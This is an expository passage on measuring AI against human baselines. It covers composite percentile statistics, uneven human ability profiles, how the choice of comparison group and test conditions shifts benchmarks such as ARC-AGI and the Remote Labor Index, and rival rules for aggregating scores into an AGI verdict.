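The 90th percentile corresponds to a z-score of 1.28, so Tomasz's ten z-scores add up to 12.8. To see how unusual that total is, we need the standard deviation of such totals across the population. The variance of the total is the sum of the ten abilities' variances, which are 1 each, plus the correlation for every ordered pair of different abilities. There are 10 × 9 = 90 such pairs, each with a correlation of 0.5, so the variance is 10 + 45 = 55 and the standard deviation is √55, or about 7.42. Tomasz's composite z-score is 12.8/7.42 ≈ 1.73, which puts him at about the 96th percentile.

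An average of ten scores varies less from person to person than a single score does, because most people's lower scores partly offset their higher ones. One person in ten scores at least 1.28 standard deviations above the mean on any given ability, but few people average that much across all ten.

Someone at the 99th percentile on each of the ten abilities has a z-score of 2.33 on each and a composite z-score of about 3.14. Only about one person in 1,200 would have an average that high, compared with one in a hundred for each ability. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in ten trillion would. The effect is reversed at the bottom of the scale, where someone at the 10th percentile on everything is at about the 4th percentile overall.

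These composite figures count everyone with an equally high average, however uneven their scores. Far fewer people match Tomasz ability by ability. In the model, about one person in 620 is at or above the 90th percentile on all ten, though about one in 24 has an average as high as his. At the 99th percentile the gap is wider still, with one person in 1,200 matching the average and roughly one in 100,000 matching every score. (The last figure relies on the normal curve holding far out in its tail, where nobody has checked it, so only its order of magnitude is worth anything.)

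So "90th percentile" can describe quite different achievements. A person or machine that reaches the 90th percentile on each of ten abilities is at the 96th percentile by average score, and more than 99% of people cannot reach that level on all ten. Averaging the ten percentiles gives 90, which understates the achievement by either measure.

### Low scores in healthy people

Real test results show the same unevenness. Neuropsychologists have studied it closely because they use batteries of tests to look for brain damage, and a doctor who treats every low score as a symptom will diagnose illness in healthy patients.

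Even a short battery produces many low scores. *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery* covers the children and adolescents whose results set the norms for an American test battery. On just five tests, 62.4% of them scored in the bottom quarter for their age at least once. About half had at least one score in the lowest 16%, and about 16% had at least one in the lowest 5%. The 62.4% figure falls between the 76% expected under the model if the five tests were unrelated and the 57% expected at ρ = 0.5.

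On longer test batteries, almost everyone has at least one weak spot. In a study published in 2004, Robert Heaton and colleagues gave 25 or more tests to 1,189 neurologically normal adults and adjusted the scores for age, sex, race and education. They found that 87% scored more than one standard deviation below average on at least one test, and 34% did so on five or more. On at least one test, 28% scored more than two standard deviations below average, a level that almost all clinicians regard as abnormal. If 25 tests were unrelated, 99% of people would have at least one score below the first threshold and 44% would have at least one below the second, so correlation between tests reduces the chance of having a low score, but not by much.

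In a study of 327 reasonably healthy adults from Baltimore and Hartford, a third scored in the lowest 16% on at least two of ten measures. In an earlier group of healthy adults, two thirds had a gap of more than three standard deviations between their best and worst scores, roughly the distance from the 7th percentile to the 93rd. When the researchers dropped each person's best and worst scores, 27% still had a gap that large.

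Binder, Iverson and Brooks (2009) reviewed studies of this kind in *To Err Is Human* and concluded that healthy adults who take a long battery of tests commonly get some abnormally low scores and show large differences between their own scores. Neither result by itself points to brain damage.

These figures count only scores far below average, which are rarer than scores just below it, so the share of people who fall below the median on at least one test must be higher. But some of the low scores are measurement error and would disappear if the person retook the test on a better day. Someone with one bad score out of twenty-five may have no lasting weakness.

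### The average man who did not exist

The best-known demonstration of uneven profiles comes from body measurements. In 1950 the United States Air Force took more than 130 measurements of each of 4,063 flying personnel, who are often described as pilots, though not all of them were. Designers were using the averages to plan clothing and equipment. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) examined how many of these men were average.

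He chose ten measurements that matter for clothing and counted a man as average on one if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. On most measurements, that range included roughly the middle 25% to 30% of the men and was at least as wide as a full clothing size. He then went through the measurements one by one, keeping only the men who were average on all of them so far. The last column below, calculated from his counts for each measurement, shows how many men would have been left if the ten measurements were independent of each other.

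| Measurement added | Men still average on everything | If the measurements were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

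Body measurements are correlated, so the middle column falls more slowly than the last, but no men were left by the end. Daniels then examined 100 measurements of one of the two men who had lasted until the ninth step. Only 62 fell in the middle 40% of the population. Another 29 were below the 30th percentile and 9 were above the 70th, so even one of the most average men in the Air Force was clearly small or large in more than a third of his dimensions. Daniels called the average man "a misleading and illusory concept" for design and recommended working with ranges. For example, about half the men would have to stoop to get through a door built for the average height.

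The study shows that a set of separate averages may not describe any real person. This comes from combining many measurements, so it applies to mental abilities as well as body measurements. If we define a typical person as someone who is average in memory, reasoning, vocabulary and a long list of other abilities, almost nobody will fit the definition.

Daniels's Air Force study counted men who were near average on every measurement, so it does not show that nobody is above average at everything. Each measurement had to fall within a narrow band, which excluded a man who was tall, broad and long in the arm. Being above the median has no upper limit, and correlation between abilities makes people much more likely to meet that condition on all of them than to be near average on all of them, because someone with a high *g* tends to be above the median on every ability. In the model with ρ =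 0.5, about one person in 220,000 is within 0.3 standard deviations of average on all ten abilities, while one in 11 is above the median on all ten.

The result also depends on Daniels's choices, as he acknowledged. With a wider band or a shorter list of measurements, some men would have been average on all of them. He thought that measurements for cockpits or seats would have given much the same result, and that almost any group of people would have too, but he tested only clothing measurements in one group of men. How closely mental abilities correlate has to be judged from mental test data, not from body measurements.

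Going by that evidence, around one person in ten is at or above the median on each of ten broad abilities. Burnell and colleagues set this standard, across their ten faculties, for the lower of the two high profiles they describe. Half of all people are above the median on any single ability, but someone who meets the standard on all ten has an unusually even set of abilities and is usually also well above average in general. An ordinary adult is above the median on some of the ten and below it on others. Longer lists make the standard harder to meet, and a list of a hundred abilities would exclude about 99 people in 100.

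## Which people the machine is compared with

A median depends on the group it is taken from, and the group discussed so far has been the whole population. AI researchers rarely test a cross-section of it. They test students, colleagues, crowd-workers or hired specialists, and the same machine can look brilliant compared with one of these groups and mediocre compared with another.

### One score, six groups

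Suppose a machine scores 70 out of 100 on a bookkeeping test that several groups of people have also taken. The figures are invented, and scores within each group follow a normal curve.

| Comparison group | Average score | Standard deviation | Where the machine's 70 falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A representative sample of adults | 50 | 15 | 91st percentile |
| Adults who finished secondary school | 53 | 14 | 89th percentile |
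| Adults with a university degree | 60 | 12 | 80th percentile |
| People who have taken a bookkeeping course | 70 | 10 | 50th percentile |
| Professional bookkeepers | 80 | 8 | 11th percentile |
| The best bookkeeper | 98 | none | 28 points short |

One newspaper could truthfully report that the machine beats nine adults in ten, and another that nearly nine professionals in ten beat it.

Researchers use all these groups. Burnell and colleagues chose the second, and another well-known definition of AGI uses a well-educated adult, which is close to the third. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret research experiments, uses a version of the last. Its developers recruited 24 researchers with experience related to the tasks, had at least two of them attempt each task, and took the best attempt as the human score.

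Comparing a machine with the best expert result on each task is a harder test than comparing it with the typical expert. If experts' results follow a normal curve, the better of two experts scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten scores 1.54 above. A different expert may do best on each task, so perhaps no single expert achieved the combined human record.

### What adults in general can do

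The best evidence about the abilities of a representative sample of adults comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the 2023 round, interviewers tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. On average across the OECD countries that took part, 26% of adults scored at Level 1 or below in literacy and 25% in numeracy. People at Level 1 in numeracy can do simple sums with whole numbers or money and find a single figure in a table, but may struggle with problems that take several steps, such as working out a proportion. The average adult scored at Level 2. Only 12% reached the top two levels in literacy and 14% in numeracy.

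Most people who write AI tests have degrees, as do most of their colleagues, so they could easily overestimate by a wide margin how comfortable the typical adult is with text and figures.

The OECD survey leaves out everyone over 65 and most of the world's poorer countries. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose comparing machines with the whole world population instead. They collected test questions with published human results, including some from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. They asked a language model to estimate what share of all living people would answer each question correctly, allowing for factors such as age, access to schooling and how much people forget after leaving school. Their difficulty scale rises by one level each time the share of people who succeed falls by a fixed factor. With a factor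 of ten, a question that 10% of people can answer is level 1, and one that 1% can answer is level 2.

In tests that predicted a full sample's results from one of its subgroups, the best version of the method made only small errors. But nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population, so the final step, extrapolating to all of humanity, has not been checked directly. The method also relies on a language model to set the human scale on which researchers will measure language models.

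### What shifts a human baseline

A human baseline is the score that people get on a test the machine also takes. That score can depend on whom researchers recruit, how they explain the task, how much time and what resources they allow, and how they combine many people's answers into one number.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how viewing conditions affect people's accuracy on questions about pictures. The study took 960 questions from ten existing tests and collected answers from 153 people. Each picture appeared either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person wanted, and the question came either before the picture or only after it. People were right 66.9% of the time when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then got the question, and 81.0% of the time when they got the question first and had no time limit. On one of the ten tests, the gap was 24 points.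 Of 20 AI models, 13 outscored the people who had the brief view, but only 6 outscored the people who had no time limit.

Readers can seldom tell which of these conditions a published comparison used. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind. Of these, 52 gave no human score, another 28 gave a score but not the number of people tested, and only one mentioned a time limit.

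Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first, giving them unlimited viewing time, and using the same questions, answer options and scoring for people and machines. Even this protocol can put people at a disadvantage. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but their participants scored 60.6% at best. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the published one covers the full test in its original format. Kang and colleagues suspect that some of the details were too small to see without zooming in, which participants couldn't do.

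Time limits matter for longer tasks too, and can even reverse the result. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe results from RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. (Newer agents might do better at 32 hours, since these results come from the Stanford AI Index of 2025.)

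Margondai and colleagues also give an example of how tools affect a baseline. An AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues, as doctors can at work. The result is a fair comparison with doctors' unaided memory and reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the system beats doctors at diagnosis in normal practice.

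Preparation can also help people. *TasteVal* paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting.

The last step is to combine people's answers. Suppose five people each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the group's answer to each question is the majority answer, the group scores 84%. If a question counts as solved whenever at least one person gets it right, the group scores 99.8%. A machine that scores 80% beats the average person in this group but scores below the majority vote and far below 99.8%. In practice people tend to make the same mistakes, so voting usually helps less than this.

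Some evaluators now expect developers to disclose such choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, the test conditions, and any important differences between the human and AI versions. It also calls for developers with no human baseline to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

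### Solvable by people or solved by the average person

The difference between averaging people's results and pooling them has caused much confusion about ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, and each one is different, so people can't prepare by memorising answers.

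According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the competition built around the tests, two people attempted the original private puzzles of version 1. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle.

Ordinary people did less well. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) paid crowd-workers $10 each to try five puzzles, with three attempts at each one. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, the average success rate was 64.2%, or 47.8% if only the first attempt counted. Yet 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried them.

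About a quarter of the 946 people in this part of the study dropped out before finishing. LeGris and colleagues recalculated the average, getting 55.9% when they assumed the dropouts would have failed all their remaining puzzles and 68.9% when they assumed the dropouts would have solved them all. They consider both assumptions unrealistic, but the range shows how much a baseline can depend on how dropouts are counted.

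Later researchers have used these figures to place AI models among people. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) illustrate a method with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 41% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The human average was 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives the model a z-score of −1.02, and they conclude that it is at about the bottom 16% of human performance. But a percentile depends on how much success rates varied from person to person, and the 22.8 points measure how much they varied from puzzle to puzzle.

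Scores varied widely in the crowd-worker study, where 33.8% of participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. A model that solves 41% outscores everyone who solved none and those who solved only one or two out of five, so it must be above the 16th percentile of this group.

The same illustration gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a z-score of +1.99 in mathematics, relative to entrants to the AIME, an American contest for school pupils who did well in an earlier round. The entrants averaged 6.24 out of 15, and most adults would probably score close to zero. The two z-scores are not directly comparable, because one measures the model against crowd-workers and the other against some of the best young mathematicians in the country.

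For version 2, the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, recruited its own panel from the general public. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 407 people made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles and solved 62% of them. The foundation then kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, and the average success rate per puzzle among those was 75%. This selection guarantees that people can solve 100% of the final puzzles, but that figure describes the panel as a whole, and a typical person would solve about three quarters of them.

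The guarantee is also fairly weak. ARC Prize says that nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average. If ten people tried a puzzle that only one adult in five could solve, there would be a 62% chance that at least two of them solved it, which is enough for the puzzle to pass. Even a puzzle that only one adult in ten could solve would pass about a quarter of the time.

The payment rules may have lowered the human scores. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each correct answer, and any puzzle they looked at for more than five seconds counted as an attempt. People could therefore earn more by skipping a hard puzzle and looking for an easier one. When the foundation later tested version 3, a few participants did rush through the tasks and abandon the difficult ones, and it excluded their sessions.

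### Version 3 and GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small computer games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, which get harder. The foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes tests with 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had finished.

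ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are deliberately easier than the private ones used for scoring AI. Players finished 42% of the games they started (145 of 342), and in 15 of the 25 games fewer than half of the players finished. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. On the same page, ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, because at least two people finished each one.

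The score depends on how many moves the AI makes as well as whether it finishes. For each level, the foundation divides a human reference number of moves by the AI's number and squares the result. If the reference is 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% for that level and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An AI that takes fewer moves than the reference gets slightly more than full marks, up to a cap. Later levels count for more.

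ARC-AGI-3 at first compared machines with the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize changed the reference to the median player because one lucky run could set a standard that was too hard to match. But this median covers only the people who completed the level, so it is a higher standard than "median human" suggests. In the game that 2 of 14 people finished, the reference number of moves for the last level comes from those two. A machine that finishes that level has already done better than the median tester, even if it takes far more moves than the reference.

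When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long sessions to fit in the model's memory.

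The standard setup is the better basis for comparing different companies' models because it is the same for all of them. Under it, Astra scored 62.7% and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Many news reports, including the technology site TNW's own, instead compared the 99.9% with that 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges.

The 99.9% figure is more relevant for comparison with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and nobody made them forget everything except their notes between moves. A setup that preserves the model's reasoning therefore gives people and machines more similar conditions. Kang and colleagues found that people's scores on picture questions depend on the conditions, and the same is true of Astra's scores.

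With its reasoning preserved and at its maximum effort setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It finished almost every level of games harder than those on which the testers had a 42% completion rate. By this test's measure, it has clearly passed the typical person. It probably also did better than any single tester would have done across all the games, although each tester attempted only about nine.

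People were much cheaper than Astra. The foundation puts their fee at about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 over 55 games, or about $342 per game. The score does not account for cost.

ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI, although some people in the industry announced in September that AGI had arrived. The foundation points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

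### Professionals on their own ground

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a much more demanding comparison group. It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in areas such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Most came from freelancers recruited through the online marketplace Upwork. These freelancers had, on average, worked 2,341 hours on the site and completed 89 earlier jobs. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest had taken more than 100 hours.

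An AI agent receives the same written brief and files the professional had. Human evaluators then compare the two pieces of work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good. The agent's score is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the newer model and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra beat the median successful tester on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, but it fell short of the professionals on about four projects in five.

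The professionals score 100% by definition, because their own work sets the standard, and no freelancer had to attempt a project outside their own trade. Mazeika and colleagues say the comparison is with the combined specialisations of many people, unlike tests that represent a single well-educated person. An animator who attempted all 240 projects would have to produce architectural drawings, marketing material and data analysis that clients would accept. The animator would probably fail on most of the projects, and an untrained adult would fail on almost all of them.

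A score of 41.3% can therefore mean that a system does worse than the professionals on most projects but is more widely employable than any one person. The index does not measure how widely employable a person is, since nobody has given all the projects to one person. It also leaves out physical labour and work that involves talking with the client, so a high score would not show that a system could replace a freelancer entirely.

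### People who have not learned the skill

The animator struggles with architecture mostly for lack of training, and the same is true of the typical adult at nearly every specialised task. If the comparison group is all adults, the median score for translating Finnish into Japanese is zero, so a machine that gets one sentence right is above the median. The same goes for reading an X-ray or writing a computer program. A standard based on what ordinary adults can do today requires almost nothing of a machine in skills that most of them have never studied.

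Most adults cannot play a proper game of chess, so one could claim that a program making random legal moves is better than the typical person. But many of those adults could play reasonably well after a few weeks of practice, and "general intelligence" in the broad sense means the capacity to learn.

A reader commenting on the online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* suggests that an AGI would have to do anything that can be done on a computer as well as the median person could after a month's training. In chess, the reader expects this to mean an Elo rating of around 1,000, which is far above what most adults can do now and far below the human record of 2,882.

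The essay's author largely accepted the idea but preferred "appropriate training" to a fixed month, and added that a machine might need the same training as a person because no system could know an organisation's confidential procedures in advance. The comparison is then about learning, which is close to ARC Prize's definition of AGI as a system that can learn whatever people can learn, just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the training problem by using games that nobody has played before.

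For existing skills, someone still has to decide how much training people get before they are compared with the machine. A month is enough to play casual chess but not to perform surgery. If people train for as long as each job requires, the standard comes close to that of professionals but does not quite reach it, because medical schools, for example, select their students and many who do badly leave. The median adult after ten years of surgical training would probably be a worse surgeon than the median surgeon.

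Testing people after a month of training would also be expensive. A hundred people studying one skill full time for a month would put in about 16,000 hours, 37 times the total play recorded in the ARC-AGI-3 study. At $20 an hour, that would cost $320,000. It would be cheaper to test people who have already taken a beginners' course, but they chose the subject and finished the course, so they probably learn it more easily than the median adult would.

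## How scores on many tasks become one verdict

Once researchers have chosen a comparison group, they can give a machine a percentile for each task. They then have to combine the percentiles into a single verdict, and two people who agree on every percentile can still disagree about whether the machine is at human level.

### One profile and seven rules

Suppose a machine takes tests of ten abilities that a representative sample of adults has also taken. The scores are invented.

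| Ability | z-score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | +2.5 | 99 |
| Reading and writing | +2.0 | 98 |
| Mathematics | +2.0 | 98 |
| Speed | +1.5 | 93 |
| Reasoning | +1.0 | 84 |
| Planning | +0.5 | 69 |
| Social understanding | +0.5 | 69 |
| Listening | +0.2 | 58 |
| Vision | −0.8 | 21 |
| Learning from experience | −2.0 | 2 |

Whether this machine is at the level of a typical adult depends on the rule for combining its scores. The figures below for people come from the model with one general factor, in which any two abilities have a correlation of 0.5.

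| Combination rule | The machine's result | At the typical adult's level? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | higher than 84% of people's averages | yes |
| Average with a cap on each ability | 85 points out of 100 | not quite |
| More than half of abilities above the median | 8 out of 10 | yes |
| At least nine in ten above the median | 8 out of 10 | no |
| Every ability above the median | 8 out of 10 | no |
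| Weakest ability | 2nd percentile | no |
| Strongest ability | 99th percentile | yes |

The ten z-scores add up to 7.4. The standard deviation of such totals among people is 7.42, so the machine's composite z-score is about +1, which puts it at the 84th percentile. In an average, strengths can make up for gaps without limit. If the machine became two standard deviations worse at learning and two better at mathematics, its average would not change.

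Capping the score for each ability prevents this. Suppose each ability earns up to ten points, with full marks at the median and proportionally fewer below it. The machine gets 80 points for the eight abilities above the median, about 4 for vision and less than 1 for learning. It earns nothing extra for being at the 99th percentile in general knowledge, and it can reach 100 only by reaching the median on every ability.

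How much looser "most tasks" is than "every task" depends on how many tasks count as "most". In the model, a person is equally likely to be above the median on any number of the ten abilities, from none to all. Five people in eleven are therefore above it on six or more, and three in eleven do as well as this machine. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, describes a test that specifies how many tasks are enough. In it, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set ten very different tasks and count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. A system with an 80% chance on each of ten unrelated tasks would complete at least eight 68% of the time, but all ten only 11% of the time.

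Under the weakest-ability rule, the other nine scores don't matter as long as they stay above the lowest one. But most people are weak in some ability too, so it would be fairer to compare the machine's lowest score with each person's lowest score. About 13% of people have at least one of the ten abilities as low as the machine's learning score, which would put the machine at the 13th percentile instead of the 2nd.

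### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI*, a framework that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, relies on a "most tasks" rule. Its grid ranks performance in rows and has two columns, one for narrow systems, which handle one task or a definite set of tasks, and one for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. Level 0, below the lowest row, is for software with no AI.

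| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated blocks on command | ChatGPT |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | smart speakers | none |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | grammar checkers | none |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | the chess computer Deep Blue | none |
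| Superhuman | better than everybody | the chess program Stockfish | none |

The comparison group is adults who have the skill in question. Todd defends this choice in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that employers don't hire random people for most jobs, so beating such people is not very interesting. Using this group raises the standard a great deal. On the invented bookkeeping test, the median professional scored 80, which is two standard deviations above the average adult. A machine at the "competent" level on that test would be at the 98th percentile of all adults.

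A competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. It may far exceed that level on some. The framework leaves open what proportion of tasks counts as most, and whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory.

If most of the tasks on the list are things people do for a living, no individual is a competent general intelligence by this standard. An accountant who ranks in the middle of her profession is competent in the narrow column. But she is unskilled at most other work, so in the general column she belongs in the same row as the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

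According to Todd, the 2025 update of the framework still rated the best AI systems "emerging". In early 2026, he listed things they did worse than almost everyone, such as managing projects that last more than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with people trying to cheat them, and learning from experience over weeks. Some of this list quickly became outdated. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

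The grid has five levels of AI performance but only two of generality. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They argue that generality comes in degrees, and grade it in steps from handling a single specialised task to handling the full range of tasks people do. A program that only plays chess, one that plays any board game, and one that does all of a hospital's paperwork are all narrow on the grid, although they differ greatly in breadth. Todd agrees that the scale is continuous and that any cutoff on it is ultimately arbitrary, but thinks the human range is the natural place to draw a line.

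A finer scale improves the description, but the description still depends on how one counts tasks. Translation between a hundred languages could count as one task or as 9,900, one for each ordered pair of languages. If a list of 10,000 tasks uses the second count, a program that can only translate performs 99% of the tasks. How well a "most tasks" rule works therefore depends on the list of tasks, and the 2023 framework does not supply one.

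### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built from a century of factor analysis and which most major IQ tests now follow. The model puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The paper adapts the broad abilities into ten components and gives each 10% of the total score.

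| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, society, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | from spelling to long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | unfamiliar problems, planning, what others believe | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | holding text, sounds and images in mind and changing them | 2% | 4% |
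| Long-term memory storage | remembering new experiences | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling things fluently without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | doing simple things quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues call these profiles jagged, meaning that a system's abilities, measured against people's, vary much more than one person's usually do. GPT-5 gets full marks in two abilities and zero in another.

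Each ability's ten points come from narrower tests. In reasoning, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe. It earned half marks for induction, finding the rule behind a set of examples, and none for adaptation, a card-sorting task that requires inferring an unstated rule from feedback. Speed consists of ten one-point tests, and both models passed only those for reading, writing and arithmetic. They failed the others, such as reacting to a signal or drawing circles with a mouse, because they handled images and sound slowly or not at all.

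The weights inside each ability are hard to justify. Planning a two-week trip around flight connections and a friend's diary earns one point, the same as judging which of two musical notes is higher. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that many other sets of weights are possible and that they weighted the ten abilities equally to prioritize breadth.

### The zero for memory

Tests of long-term memory storage ask a system to recall the name of someone it met yesterday, or to format a balance sheet the way the user explained earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero because they did not keep learning after training. In the commentary *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott, one of whom co-wrote the definition, argue that this is the only gap that needs a breakthrough. They expect ordinary engineering to close the rest.

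Whether the zero is fair depends on what counts as part of the system. Developers often give a model its earlier conversations to reread, or let it search a database of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because strength in one ability hides weakness in another, and they expect them to fail once a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. But a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers also uses one ability to support another, and GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that allows this. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, with its built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose where the model ends and the tools begin. They admit that if the system can look up the answers, a test of historical memory measures only its ability to search, so people taking the same test should have the same tools.

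Hendrycks and colleagues had added no newer systems to the definition's website by August 2026, so their 57% is the score of a model from the summer of 2025 and is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030.

### Does the average decide anything?

The total is an average of scores that are each capped at the level of a well-educated adult, so superhuman performance in mathematics earns no extra credit. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100%, which requires reaching the cap on every test. The final verdict therefore depends on meeting a threshold on every ability, and the average affects only how close a system appears to be.

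A lower pass mark lets strong scores make up for a serious weakness. At just over 95%, the threshold in Khoja's forecast, a system could miss nearly half the marks for long-term memory storage and still pass if it had full marks elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. That comparison fits poorly with adding up scores, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

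People would also find it hard to score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything the tests cover, and that a college degree is not enough to reach it. Their sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the value of a constant in a definite integral. Many lawyers would miss all three. A deaf lawyer would also lose most of the points for auditory processing, although nobody doubts that deaf people have general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues published totals for two AI models but none for people, so the share of well-educated adults who would pass is unknown.

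### A score that penalises gaps

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) keeps the ten abilities but rejects the average, because it lets exceptional ability in one area make up for total failure in another. Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs durable long-term memory. He also points to engineering, where the weakest component often limits the whole system.

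He replaces the average with a family of averages:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the share of full marks a system has in ability *i*, *n* is the number of abilities, and the exponent *p* controls how far strengths can make up for gaps. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. When *p* is 0, the formula is undefined, so Fourati uses its limit, the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores dominate. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

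If a system has only two abilities and scores 90% on one and 10% on the other, its ordinary average is 50%, its geometric mean is 30%, its harmonic mean is 18% and its minimum is 10%. A system that scores 50% on both would get 50% on all four measures.

Fourati considers the minimum useless for tracking progress, since it stays the same when every ability except the weakest improves. He considers the ordinary average too generous. His final score is the mean of AGIₚ over *p* from −1 to 1. He applied it to the published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

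| Exponent *p* | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| **Final score, averaged over *p*** | **7%** | **24%** |

(Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total of Hendrycks and colleagues.)

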